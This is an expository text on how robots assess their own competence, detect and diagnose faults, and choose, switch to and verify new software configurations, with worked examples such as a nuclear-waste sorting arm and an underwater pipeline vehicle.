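A robot could avoid some of these failures if it knew beforehand that they were likely. Frasca and colleagues developed software that gives each action a success probability and updates it after every attempt. Before starting a new task, the robot estimates its chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Ten steps at 99% each give about 90%. If the robot has never tried a basic action, the software assumes 50%. The team demonstrated the system on a small humanoid robot, which could discuss its chances before, during and after a task.

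Estimates made before a task go out of date when conditions change. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) therefore describes a method that keeps comparing the robot's predictions with its observations and recalculates its confidence when they diverge. The robot in *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020) assesses whether its surroundings are familiar. If they are not, it asks a person whether it can cope there, and it can later apply the answer to similar places.

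In 2018, four American universities (Carnegie Mellon, Brigham Young, Tufts and Massachusetts Lowell) began a larger project. It had $7.5 million for five years, according to The Robot Report's *Teaching robots to assess their performance* (2018). *Teaching robots to sort out their issues* (2018) reports that the US Department of Defense funded the project, which is called Self-assessment and Understanding of Competence and Conditions to Ensure System Success (SUCCESS).

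*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) defines proficiency as the probability and extent of success within a given time, under given variations in the environment, and relative to a given standard. By this definition, whether a robot arm can sort waste is answerable only if the question specifies all three conditions, as in "Can it sort forty pieces by noon in this light, dropping at most one?"

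The project's main technical result is a method that Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, tested on two simulated robots and a real Sawyer arm. Engineers list the assumptions behind the robot's programs, such as "the camera sees the expected colours" or "nothing moves except the robot", and write a checker for each. They add a few progress checkers. The robot then estimates how long the task will take:

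predicted total time = time elapsed + planned time remaining × η

The factor η comes from past runs in which the checkers gave similar readings. The Sawyer arm had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks, at about nine seconds a move. If 60 seconds have passed and twelve moves remain, the plan needs another 108 seconds. If similar past runs took twice as long as planned, η is 2 and the predicted total is 60 + 2 × 108 = 276 seconds, just within the limit. If η is 2.5, the total is 330 seconds and the robot should predict failure.

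Checks on assumptions gave useful predictions much earlier than checks on progress. When the researchers added camera noise a minute into a simulated run, the estimate based on assumptions fell at once, while the estimate based on progress stayed high for a long time because the first minute had gone well. But the self-assessment for one simulated robot took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the navigation programs. Some smaller sets of checkers worked nearly as well, so a designer doesn't need to write all of them.

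A robot's estimate of its chances of success may be wrong. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, added a second assessment that estimates whether the first is correct. It is based on how closely the situation resembles past runs, how decisive the first prediction was and how far the task has advanced. AUROC, a standard score for how well predictions separate two groups, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On the Sawyer arm, it rose from 0.774 to 0.948, and the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 24.4% to 2.6%.

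In the simulated navigation task, the second assessment scored 0.939 at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Giving the extra training data to the original method instead raised its score at telling successes from failures from 0.916 to 0.985. The two scores are not strictly comparable because they measure different things, but the result suggests that more training data can help more than another layer of assessment.

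Guarino and colleagues used a language model to make the assessment. Before writing a program for the robot, the model checks the written description and the live ROS system, and reports a task as blocked if the evidence does not support it. With the description, the model took 50 minutes to produce a working program for moving a drink can, and four of its ten grasp attempts succeeded. Without the description, all 19 attempts failed over 110 minutes. Each result comes from a single simulated run.

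### Forecasting trouble with a digital twin

Writing a checker for every assumption takes a lot of work, but a neural network can instead learn normal behaviour from recordings. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-Adaptive Robots with AI-Powered Digital Twins* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, ODiSAR. It uses a digital twin, a software model of a particular machine that runs alongside the machine and receives its current data. The twin uses recent measurements to forecast how the robot will behave next, so that the robot can react before a problem occurs.

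ODiSAR cannot calculate an ordinary residual for a forecast because there is no observed value to compare it with yet. Its network therefore also reconstructs its own forecast, which it has learned to do well for normal behaviour. A large reconstruction error suggests that the robot is heading into unfamiliar conditions. The software also repeats the forecast several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and treats the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. The reconstruction error and the uncertainty each have a threshold of the mean plus k standard deviations. A confident alarm could start an adaptation immediately, and a person could review an uncertain one.

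Isaku and colleagues tested ODiSAR on a ferry in a simulator made by Kongsberg Maritime and on a simulated office robot from PAL Robotics. Wind, waves and currents disturbed the ferry for seven minutes of each 20-minute run. The team added noise to the office robot's odometry, its running estimate of its own movement, for 80 seconds. The comparison method used only the forecasting error. The F1 score in the table combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of abnormal stretches caught.

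| | Ferry | Office robot |
|---|---|---|
| ODiSAR, AUROC | 0.975 | 0.965 |
| Forecasting error only, AUROC | 0.954 | 0.966 |
| ODiSAR, F1 for abnormal behaviour | 94% | 89% |
| Forecasting error only, F1 for abnormal behaviour | 64% | 84% |

On the office robot, the simpler method separated normal from abnormal behaviour as well as ODiSAR did, and ODiSAR's advantage came from a better-placed threshold. ODiSAR marked 51% of the stretches from this robot as confidently abnormal and none as uncertain, which Isaku and colleagues interpret as possible overconfidence.

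The figures also depend on how common the disturbances were. On the ferry, ODiSAR could detect about 95% of abnormal stretches while raising false alarms in about 5% of normal ones. That works well when a third of the run is abnormal, but if only one stretch in 1,000 were abnormal, about 2% of the alarms would be real.

With each alarm, ODiSAR lists the three measurements with the largest reconstruction errors. For the ferry these often included roll, which makes sense in high waves. But unusual roll could also come from shifted cargo or a bad sensor, so the list describes symptoms and the robot would still need to find the cause. Tests on real faults are scarce because, as the team found, disturbing the sensors or motors of a physical robot is difficult and potentially unsafe.

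### Robots run by a single neural network

Vision-language-action models make diagnosis harder. Each is a single large neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into the robot's movements. It has no separate recognition program or movement planner, so a diagnosis program has far fewer components to trace a fault to.

*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, a method that looks for the cause of a failure inside the robot's neural network. MIND breaks the network's internal activity into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. It gives a feature a name such as "gripper near the bowl" only if the name still fits on new runs. When a gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, MIND checks the features for closing the gripper and for being near the bowl. If only the closing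 feature is active, MIND reports that the network commanded the gripper to close too early. If both are active, the more likely cause is an error in the network's estimate of the bowl's position.

MIND raises an alarm only when its score stays above the threshold for several video frames in a row. On one widely used model, it raised half as many false alarms as a monitor that used the raw activity, and its AUROC was 0.991 compared with 0.988. Waiting for several frames filters out brief noise, but it adds much less evidence than independent checks would because successive frames are nearly identical.

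A correct alarm is useful only if the robot can act on it. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the states of simulated robots at many points during their tasks, restarted the robots from those points and tried different responses. In one set of 481 runs, 66 failed. Only 14 of those failures had a point from which carrying on would have given at least an even chance of success. Adding a scripted recovery, in which the arm pauses, backs off and tries again, raised that number to 34.

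They also calculated how many false alarms a robot can afford if it stops and starts again at every alarm. With p as the share of runs that fail, the formula amounts to:

affordable false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure ÷ average cost of a false alarm)

In tests where up to one run in seven failed, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would be worth using only if it raised false alarms in no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of successful runs. If failures fell to one in 1,000 runs, and each caught failure still saved as much and each false alarm still wasted as much, the limit would be roughly one false alarm in 5,000 successful runs. However, this calculation counts only time and restarts. A failure that spills radioactive waste does far more harm than a wasted attempt, so a nuclear operator could reasonably accept more false alarms.

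Language models can also help with more conventional robots by reading error messages and suggesting causes. *ROS Help Desk* (2025) describes one such system, which identified the correct error for every type of fault its developers introduced. The developers caution that these faults were simple and that more complicated ones would need more complicated analysis. They also did not make finding the underlying cause a main measure of success, because the artificial faults were too unlike real ones.

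### Faults that escape the monitor

Slow drift can go undetected indefinitely if the monitor keeps recalculating what counts as normal. The camera described earlier usually misplaces the mark by 1 millimetre, and its alarm is set at 2.5. If it sags on its bracket by 0.05 millimetres a day, an average reading reaches the threshold after 30 days. But if the software recalculates the mean and threshold every day from the past week's readings, perhaps to allow for changes in temperature, the mean follows about four days behind the drift, and an average reading never exceeds it by more than about 0.2 millimetres. After a year the error would have grown by about 18 millimetres without an alarm.

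The remedy is to keep the original reference as well. Averaging also helps, because the mean of 25 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 millimetres. The threshold for that mean could be 1.3 millimetres, which the drift would reach in six days.

Damage that affects a sensor and its monitor together is harder to detect. Two cameras of the same make, at the same distance from the waste, lose sharpness at about the same rate, so comparing them doesn't reveal the damage. A different kind of sensor or a record of the dose each camera has received gives better evidence. A monitor on the robot's own computer would fail along with it, so a system outside the cell must raise an alarm when the monitor stops reporting. Even a fixed reference mark can cause a false alarm, because a knock to the table would move the mark and make a working camera look faulty.

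In one test by Cao, Gautam and colleagues, a person spent the first minute moving each block just before the Sawyer arm could grasp it. The checker for detecting moving objects did not work properly, so the estimate based on assumptions continued to predict success. The progress checkers showed the problem within 30 to 40 seconds. In a simulated run, the researchers damaged a robot's wheels so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers registered the problem, but the damage was more than twice as severe as any in the training runs, and the robot kept predicting success for a long time.

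Other faults go unnoticed because nobody wrote a check for them. The same team left out a checker for the camera's calibration because calibration errors are hard to detect in real time, even though they would make a sorting arm miss its pieces. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) notes that identifying and testing every assumption in a design is generally very difficult.

Language models may help identify more of the faults a robot could have. In *Identifying Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Robotics with Large Language Models*, Sartaj, Boudjadar and colleagues (2025) asked ten models what could go wrong with four industrial robots. The eight practitioners who reviewed the answers agreed with 63% to 88% of them, depending on the robot and the model, and some of the problems were new to them. In a follow-up, *Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs*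 (2026), 16 practitioners rated the usefulness of a tool for this purpose at 3.75 out of 5. These scores show that the suggestions are plausible, but they don't measure how many faults are still missing.

A diagnosis program can allow for this by including "none of these" among the possible causes. Otherwise, the probabilities for the arm, gripper, software and camera must add up to 100%, and one of them will appear to be the cause even if the real cause is oil on the waste. When "none of these" is included, each test that clears a listed component makes an unlisted cause more likely. If the arm picks up the test block, the software reads the stored picture correctly and a second camera gives the same positions, but the grasps still fail, the robot should report an unknown fault and stop replacing parts.

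## Choosing a new configuration and switching to it

Once the software has traced the missed grasps to the overhead camera, it can choose among several kinds of change. The smallest is a new setting, such as a longer exposure. The managing system can replace a component by stopping one camera driver and starting another. It can also change the connections, so that the location program takes its images from a camera already running for another purpose. The robot can also change its plans and goals, for example by sorting only the large pieces until someone repairs the camera.

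One change to a robot's configuration often requires another. *MROS* (Bozhinoski, Garzon Oviedo and colleagues, 2021) describes two variants of a navigation program for a wheeled robot. One uses a laser scanner, drives at up to 0.5 metres per second and allows a margin of 0.5 metres around obstacles. The other uses a 3D camera, drives at up to 0.3 metres per second and allows a margin of 0.8 metres. If the robot switched to the camera but kept the old speed and margin, it would be running a combination no engineer had intended.

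Dennis and colleagues name three triggers for reconfiguration:

- **Hardware:** a part fails, or someone adds a new one.
- **Control software:** the agent detects errors in a controller, or finds a better controller.
- **The agent itself:** the hardware and controllers stay the same, but the agent changes its goals, its plans, its knowledge or the planning program it prefers.

Improvements as well as faults can therefore trigger reconfiguration. Peldszus, Brugali and colleagues (2025), in *Software Reconfiguration in Robotics*, reviewed 78 research papers. About 44% mentioned changes in the robot's surroundings as a reason for reconfiguring, 42% the needs of its task and 32% faults. Only four papers mentioned safety.

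### The choice as a calculation

Suppose the robot has a set of possible configurations, and its self-model predicts the accuracy, energy use and speed of each. Choosing one is then a constrained optimisation:

choose the configuration c with the highest value of w₁·A(c) + w₂·E(c) + w₃·T(c),

provided that all of c's requirements are met and all safety limits hold.

A, E and T are scores for accuracy, energy and time. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better, so a configuration that uses little energy has a high E. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ add up to 1 and reflect how much each score matters for the task. The sum leaves out the safety limits because if safety were a fourth score, a large enough saving in time could outweigh it.

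Dennis and colleagues' example of a noisy camera with two less precise backups shows how the calculation works. Suppose the sorting arm can grasp most pieces if the position error is at most 6 millimetres, and each piece may take up to 40 seconds and 15 kilojoules. The arm's speed also has a safety limit, which is lower with the backup cameras because they deliver images less often.

Each backup camera alone measures a piece's position to within 8 millimetres 95% of the time. If the two cameras' errors are independent, averaging their measurements divides that error by √2, to 5.7 millimetres. Taking four pictures of each piece with each camera halves it to 2.8 millimetres.

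| Configuration | Error | Time per piece | Energy per piece | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty main camera | 20 mm | 15 s | 5 kJ | No, too inaccurate |
| One backup, reduced speed | 8 mm | 20 s | 6 kJ | No, too inaccurate |
| Both backups, full speed | 5.7 mm | 15 s | 5 kJ | No, breaks the speed limit |
| Both backups, reduced speed | 5.7 mm | 20 s | 6 kJ | Yes |
| Both backups, reduced speed, four pictures | 2.8 mm | 32 s | 9 kJ | Yes |

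Only the last two configurations get a score. One simple way to score them is by the share of each limit that they leave unused. With single pictures, the scores are 1 − 5.7/6 = 0.05 for accuracy, 0.6 for energy and 0.5 for time. With four pictures, they are 0.53, 0.4 and 0.2. If the operator is in a hurry and sets the weights at 0.3 for accuracy, 0.1 for energy and 0.6 for time, single pictures have the higher weighted total, 0.38 to 0.32. If the weights for accuracy and time are swapped, four pictures have the higher total, 0.42 to 0.24. A person has to choose the weights, because the calculation cannot determine which ones are right.

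If the robot switches to single pictures from both backups, it must change the accuracy recorded in its self-model to 5.7 millimetres and check whether its task is still feasible. That accuracy is good enough for lengths of pipe, but small bolts might need an error below 3 millimetres. The robot could take four pictures for the bolts only, or leave them for a person. If every piece needed an error below 2 millimetres, no configuration would qualify, and the robot should stop and report this.

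The predictions may also be wrong. Averaging reduces random noise but does not help if a knock has shifted both cameras in the same direction. The agent in the design by Dennis and colleagues therefore keeps monitoring results after a change and may reverse the change if accuracy has fallen. For the sorting arm, lower accuracy would also suggest that the original diagnosis was wrong.

### Ways of finding the best configuration

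The simplest method is a list of fixed rules, such as "if the main camera fails, use both backups at reduced speed". Rules are quick, and engineers can read and test them one by one. But ten components that can each be working or broken give 1,024 combinations, too many to write a rule for each. About a fifth of the papers that Peldszus and colleagues reviewed used rules, while 37% used models of the robot from which the software works out what to do.

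Metacontrol is a model-based approach of this kind. It uses an ontology, a formal description of the kinds of things in a system and how they are related. As in ROSA, each function of the robot has one or more designs that can provide it. General rules apply to any robot described in these terms, such as the rule that a design is unavailable if a component it needs has failed.

MROS implements Metacontrol for robots that run on ROS. One monitor compares the programs that are running with those that should be. Others measure qualities such as safety and energy use, and report how far each is from its required level. If a goal is no longer being met, the software looks for alternative designs. As in the formula above, it discards those that fall short of a required level and selects the one with the highest score from the rest.

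Bozhinoski and colleagues tried MROS on a two-armed robot with a mobile base that builds a pyramid from wooden blocks. If one arm bumps lightly into something, a built-in safety function prevents it from moving again. An alternative design needs only one arm, because the base drives the robot to any block that is out of reach. The robot also had two sets of camera settings for different light conditions. In experiments with this robot and another that drove around a factory floor, MROS improved performance and robustness. But engineers still had to list the alternatives and estimate the quality of each beforehand.

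Metacontrol changes the robot's software but leaves its task plan to another program. This can be a problem when the software configuration and the plan depend on each other. Rezende Silva and colleagues give the example of a robot whose battery runs low while it is driving. The robot needs a configuration that uses less energy, a recharging step added to its plan, and a route that suits the new configuration. Their managing system, ROSA, therefore describes tasks and software in the same model.

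Considering the software architecture and the task plan together multiplies the number of possible combinations. Cámara, Schmerl and Garlan, in *Software Architecture and Task Plan Co-Adaptation for Mobile Service Robots*, note that there are often too many to explore adequately while the robot is running. Their method first generates possible configurations and then compares them using probabilistic model checking, which calculates how likely each outcome is across all possible runs of a model.

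The best configuration for the sorting arm depends on the probability of a miss and the time each miss adds. If the position errors follow a bell curve, an arm that takes single pictures will exceed the 6-millimetre tolerance on about 4% of pieces. If each miss adds a one-minute retry, the average time per piece rises from 20 seconds to about 22, still well below the 32 seconds needed with four pictures. But if an operator has to spend ten minutes on each miss, the average becomes 44 seconds and taking four pictures is faster.

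The method of Cámara and colleagues takes an average of 15.1 seconds to produce a plan, according to Rezende Silva and colleagues. Peldszus and colleagues give lower figures for the same work, 5.57 seconds to generate the configurations and 5.94 seconds to check them. Either delay is acceptable for an arm that has stopped over a table, but an underwater vehicle drifting at half a metre per second would travel more than seven metres in 15 seconds. Such a vehicle could use a fixed rule to enter a safe state immediately and then plan more carefully.

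One of the reviewed papers proposes trying configurations until one works, which would avoid the planning altogether. But a robot that handles radioactive waste could drop a piece each time a trial fails.

### Testing the methods on an underwater pipeline

In *SUAVE*, Rezende Silva, Päßler and colleagues (2023) created the simulated pipeline inspection that they later used to test ROSA. They designed it as a shared test for managing systems. During the mission, the underwater vehicle's thrusters fail and conditions in the water become unfavourable. The vehicle's own software is separate from the managing system, so researchers can test different managing systems on the same vehicle.

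They measure the total mission time or the length of pipeline the vehicle inspects. Both depend on how well the vehicle responds to changes in water clarity. Searching from high above the seabed lets it see a wider strip, but in murky water it may miss the pipeline. Always staying low avoids this but slows the search. A vehicle that can change its altitude can rise to search faster when the water is clear.

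The vehicle did better on these measures with Metacontrol than without adaptation. This improvement was fairly easy to achieve, because the designers of the test knew which problems would occur and had provided a response to each. The low battery that ROSA handled was a harder problem, because the vehicle had to change its task as well as its software.

### Making the switch

A robot is usually in the middle of something when it needs to reconfigure. The sorting arm might be halfway to a bin with a piece of waste in its gripper. A careful switch to the backup cameras would go like this:

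1. Bring the affected parts to rest. The arm puts down what it is holding and stops, and the movement planner accepts no new positions.
2. Transfer any stored information that the new components need.
3. Start the new components and connect them once they are ready.
4. Confirm that they work, for instance by locating the fixed mark on the table.
5. If they don't, go back to the previous configuration or stop safely.

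The information to transfer might be a map or a history of sensor readings. For the sorting arm, it includes a list of the pieces already sorted. But some information should not be transferred. If the location program has been averaging positions over the past minute, those averages contain the faulty camera's errors, and copying them would carry the errors into the new configuration.

If the new driver starts publishing on the image topic before the old one has stopped, the location program receives images from two viewpoints in turn, and the positions it calculates jump back and forth. One solution is to start the new driver on a separate topic, check its images there, and connect it to the image topic only after the old driver has stopped.

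Even a change of settings can go wrong if a program reads a mix of old and new values. Peldszus and colleagues found several ways programmers prevent this. Some programs read new settings only at the start of each cycle. Others lock the settings during an update, or pause their work and then resume it.

Undoing a failed change is simplest if the robot treats the whole change as a single unit. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Steinbauer-Wagner (2022), in *The Need for a Meta-Architecture for Robot Autonomy*, describe an earlier proposal in which a separate manager oversees every change. If any part of the change fails, the manager leaves the system as it was. This works for software, but it can't put a dropped canister back in the gripper. The previous configuration may also rely on a broken camera, in which case a safe stop is the better fallback.

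Only two of the 78 papers measured how long it takes to switch whole components, reporting 0.47 and 4.2 seconds. Even the shorter time can be too long if the gripper is holding something. Some grippers hold an object with a spring or a mechanical lock and need no commands to keep their grip. Others need a motor or suction pump to keep running, and may let go if the program controlling them stops. A dropped object falls 1.1 metres in 0.47 seconds, so it would probably hit the table before the new program was running.

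Some dangers remain even with a firm grip. Some gripper software opens and closes the fingers when it starts, to find the limits of their travel, which would also drop the load. If the arm is still moving at a quarter of a metre per second, it will travel about a metre in 4.2 seconds without new information from the cameras.

Putting the load down before switching is safest. The sorting arm can do this even with a broken camera, because its joint sensors can guide it to a tray at a stored position. If the fault is in the arm itself, the robot may have to hold the load where it is. In that case, the switch must not affect the program that controls the gripper.

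### Robots that keep switching

A robot can waste a lot of time switching back and forth between two configurations. The underwater vehicle, for example, has a visibility limit of 3.25 for its high search altitude. If successive measurements were 3.3, 3.2, 3.3 and 3.2 and the vehicle acted on each one, it would change altitude every time, wasting time and energy. The sorting arm would also have to stop, put down its load and check the mark on the table each time it switched cameras.

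Engineers usually prevent this by using two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis. The vehicle might leave the high altitude when visibility falls below 3.25 but return only when it rises above 3.75. Measurements that vary between 3.2 and 3.3 would then cause at most one change. Engineers can also require the robot to stay in each configuration for a minimum time, but they must exempt faults that threaten safety.

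The robot can also include the cost of the change in its choice. If a switch takes 60 seconds and the new configuration saves 12 seconds per piece, the robot recovers the cost after five pieces. With three pieces left, it should stay as it is. Swanbeck and Pryor (2026), in *Lifelong Robot Recomposition via Persistent Categorical Modeling*, define a cost of change that adds up a weight for every component added or removed:

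cost of change = sum of wₐ over every component a that is in only one of the two configurations

Swanbeck and Pryor's software assigns a cost to changing components, with a higher weight for those that are harder to replace. It can put minimizing this cost first, so that it changes only what it must. In one test, a slightly cheaper camera became available to a robot that already had a working one. Two other planning programs switched to the cheaper camera, which meant adding or removing four components. Swanbeck and Pryor's software kept the existing camera and changed nothing, although the total cost was slightly higher.

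None of these measures helps if the robot does not keep a record of why it switched. After the sorting arm turns off its overhead camera, the monitor receives no more bad images from it. If the software takes the lack of alarms as a sign that the camera is working, it will switch back to that camera, normally the better one, detect the fault again and switch away again. A component withdrawn because of a fault should therefore have to pass a test before the robot uses it again.

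### How common reconfiguration is in practice

Most working robots do very little of this. Peldszus and colleagues reviewed papers and examined the code of open-source systems built with ROS. Of the 114 systems they could access, 48 used software libraries that make reconfiguration possible. The table shows what those 48 did, and some appear in more than one row.

| What the system can change while running | Number of systems |
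|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 |
| Settings | 28 |
| Individual functions | 9 |
| Whole components | 3 |

Two of the three systems in the last row are versions of the same software for ROS and ROS 2. A typical settings change was a new image rate for a camera. All the systems accepted new settings from outside rather than choosing their own, and few checked whether the values were plausible.

By contrast, 58% of the 78 research papers describe replacing whole components. The gap may exist because ordinary robots don't need such changes yet. Tools may also contribute, since ROS lets programmers start and stop components but provides little help with deciding when to do so or handling the transition. Peldszus and colleagues did find a self-driving system that uses different motion planners for following a lane, changing lanes and parking. Commercial robots with private code could differ from the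 open-source ones in the study.

In *Software architecture-based self-adaptation in robotics*, Alberts, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2025) selected 37 studies of robots that adapt by changing their software architecture. They describe the field as fragmented, with many ideas unexplored or not shared effectively between research communities.

### Configurations that nobody listed

Most methods described so far choose from alternatives that engineers prepared in advance. A robot that could assemble new configurations might recover from failures that nobody foresaw. In *ReFrESH*, Cui had software do this by brute force, trying every combination. Ten functions with three options each give 59,049 combinations. Twenty such functions give about 3.5 billion, which would take 40 days to check at a thousand per second. Cui also laid the groundwork for a more efficient search guided by an ontology.

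Swanbeck and Pryor use a solver instead, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and numerical conditions. Engineers describe each piece of hardware, each program and each behaviour by what it requires and what it provides. The solver combines them into a configuration that achieves the goal, and at the same time fills in details such as settings and topic names. Some conditions are strict. Others are preferences, and the solver minimises

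c + w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₘzₘ,

where c is the quantity to be kept low, such as energy use, and each z is 1 if the configuration violates a preference and 0 if it does not. The result resembles the earlier formula, with penalties in place of scores.

They tested this on a four-legged robot that worked with a human teammate to search a building for people. When the robot went beyond its 10-metre communication range, it generated a plan to walk back. When it entered a dark room, a check on the brightness of its images failed. The solver found a new configuration with a thermal camera, and the teammate swapped the cameras by following instructions in a headset. The robot changed its own software and then found a person in the dark.

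On the robot's computer, the solver took 4.9 to 6.7 seconds for these problems. Another planning program took about one second or less, but it did not find the best solution to the communication problem. Engineers also had to rewrite parts of that program's model to handle some later changes to smaller test problems. The solver handled all of those changes without edits to its model.

When no configuration works, the solver can also identify why. In a test with a $500 budget for parts, it took 0.08 seconds to trace the problem, among 94 conditions, to the $20,000 laser scanner. It then calculated that the budget would have to rise by $19,860. In the full procedure, the robot reports the cause to an operator and waits for approval before relaxing any requirement. This would suit a nuclear site. If no configuration of the sorting arm had an error below 6 millimetres, the robot could report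 that one had an error of 6.5 millimetres, and a person could decide whether that was acceptable.

In a sealed cell, no teammate can swap cameras, so the robot could use only hardware already installed. The solver also depends on accurate descriptions. Swanbeck and Pryor treated images from the thermal and ordinary cameras as interchangeable, which works for finding warm people in a dark room but would not work for pieces of waste at the same temperature as the table. Unless the model included this difference between the cameras, the solver would accept the thermal camera and the arm would barely be able to see the waste.

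If a necessary component does not exist, the solver can work out what that component would have to require and provide. In one case, a program needed a photograph and no component supplied one. The solver described the missing step, but people had to write the program to take the photograph.

A language model might be able to write such a program. The model that Guarino and colleagues used inspects a live ROS system and writes programs for the robot's tasks, but it does not redesign the underlying system. To do that, it would need to understand how the existing programs fit together. *Can Large Language Models Assist the Comprehension of ROS2 Software Architectures?* (2026) examines this question. A cautious design could have the language model propose a change and a solver test it against the self-model. The solver would reject a connection to a topic that doesn't exist, but it would still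 accept the thermal camera if its description were wrong.

Running a language model on the robot would also take up a lot of memory. Peldszus and colleagues found that a model with 72 billion parameters needed 40 gigabytes. The search robot's computer has 64 gigabytes in total, so the robot might have to shut down some of its other software before it could use the model.

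## Checking a change before and while it runs

Ten functions with three options each give 59,049 configurations, and a robot could in principle switch from any of these to any other. The number of possible switches is therefore

59,049 × 59,048 = 3,486,725,352.

At one minute per test, trying each switch once would take about 6,600 years. Even then, engineers would have tested each switch in only one situation, and switching cameras while the gripper is empty is very different from switching them while it holds a canister.

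Testing the 30 options separately would not be enough, because options can affect one another. The wheeled robot, for example, needed a lower speed and a wider safety margin when it changed sensors. A robot that changed only one function at a time would have 20 possible switches from each configuration, or about 1.2 million in total. Testing them all would take a little over two years, which might be feasible in simulation. But engineers have no list of switches to test for software like Swanbeck and Pryor's, which assembles configurations that nobody specified at design time.

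Engineers have four main options: proving properties of the program that makes the decisions, checking each change when the robot proposes it, monitoring the assumptions behind its approval, and keeping a small safety layer that reconfiguration cannot alter.

### Proving what the decision-maker will choose

A robot's arm and cameras can be in infinitely many physical states, but a rational agent works with discrete statements such as "the picture is sharp". This makes it possible to check every decision the agent could take. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) do this in *Verifying autonomous systems* with AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), a model checker for agent programs.

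AJPF runs the agent's actual code on a modified Java virtual machine. Whenever the agent could receive a piece of information from outside, AJPF explores both the case where it arrives and the case where it doesn't. It checks the required property in every branch and returns any run that violates it. Five yes-or-no inputs give 32 combinations after one round of new information and 1,024 after two, so the check becomes too large unless the agent works with few inputs.

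The team applied AJPF to an agent that controlled a simulated unmanned aircraft. They checked it against three of the Rules of the Air, one of which requires aircraft approaching each other head-on to turn right. In logical form, the rule is

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right)).

The square means "always" and B means "the agent believes". Whenever the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it must believe that the aircraft's direction is to the right. Another rule forbids taxiing without clearance, and the third forbids turning right near an aerodrome while navigating, unless air traffic control says otherwise. The two rules about turning could conflict if another aircraft approached during a navigational turn. The model checker tries all combinations of inputs, so it can expose such inconsistencies in the rules.

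Both halves of the head-on formula are about the agent's beliefs. If the sensors miss the other aircraft, the agent never believes that anything is approaching, and the formula stays true even when the aircraft are about to collide. The proof also doesn't establish that a right turn will avoid the other aircraft. Fisher, Dennis and Webster accept this limit because nobody can model the real world exactly. They compare the agent to people, whom we consider safe if they competently choose the safest option given the information they have.

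That distinction would help an investigator, who would know to check the sensors and the self-model before the plans. It helps a nuclear operator less, because a dropped canister does the same damage whether or not the robot's mistaken belief caused the drop.

Engineers can prove more if they make assumptions about the rest of the system. Fisher, Dennis and Webster could not prove that a satellite would always stay on its path, but they could prove that it would intend to return whenever it believed it had left. One failed proof led them to a bug. If a new instruction arrived while the satellite was recovering from a broken fuel line, it could try to move to two places at once.

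For the sorting arm, a useful property to prove would be that the agent never selects full speed while it believes it is using the backup cameras. The proof would cover every sequence of decisions that leads to those cameras, however many configurations there are, but only for the plans the agent had at the time. If the agent rewrites its description of an action or adopts a newly generated plan, the property needs a new proof. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had not yet considered planning and learning in any detail.

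### Checking each change as the robot proposes it

The Legitimate step of the MAPLE-K loop checks only the changes the robot plans to make. A sorting arm that reconfigured once a week would need about 520 checks in ten years instead of several billion.

The Legitimate step comes from RoboSAPIENS, a European research project that began in January 2024 and is due to run until the end of 2026. In *Formal Architectural Patterns for Adaptive Robotic Software*, Baxter, van Acker and colleagues explain why this step is separate from planning. The planner may use a neural network, which cannot always guarantee that a plan meets the safety requirements. They therefore bar the Legitimate step from using neural networks and the robot from adapting the step. If the step accepts a plan, the Execute step carries it out. If it rejects the plan, the planner must produce another or the robot uses a default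 safe plan.

One check for the sorting arm might concern its stopping distance. Suppose the arm must be able to stop within 10 centimetres when something unexpected appears in its path. The distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a),

where v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the deceleration. Assume that the arm slows by 1 metre per second every second and that processing an image takes 0.1 seconds. The main camera delivers an image about every 0.03 seconds, and the backups deliver one every 0.2 seconds.

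| Proposed configuration | Speed | Longest delay | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main camera | 0.25 m/s | 0.13 s | 6.4 cm | Accept |
| Backup cameras | 0.25 m/s | 0.30 s | 10.6 cm | Reject |
| Backup cameras | 0.20 m/s | 0.30 s | 8.0 cm | Accept |

The result depends on the numbers in the self-model. If the brakes have worn and the arm now slows at half the recorded rate, the last configuration needs 10 centimetres to stop, which leaves no margin. The planner and the Legitimate step use the same wrong value, so the Legitimate step does not catch the planner's mistake.

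MAPLE-K specifies where the check goes in the loop, but engineers still have to write it. In the project's starter example, rpio's *Hello world*, the Legitimate step checks only that the planner finished within its time limit. That is reasonable for a tutorial, but it shows that a system isn't necessarily safe just because it has a Legitimate step.

Baxter and colleagues tested the loop on a TurtleBot 4, a small wheeled research robot, whose laser scanner was partly blocked. The software estimated which directions the robot could not see and planned the shortest series of turns that would bring them into view. In many cases the robot navigated effectively with much of its view blocked, though more slowly. The team gives no success rates.

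Tests on the physical robot revealed two problems that had not appeared in simulation. Noise in the scanner's data looked like brief blockages and made the robot spin unnecessarily. The scanner's driver also did not fully follow the ROS 2 specification, which made it hard to tell a blockage from an object out of range. A Legitimate step that relied on the same simulation could have approved a plan affected by either problem.

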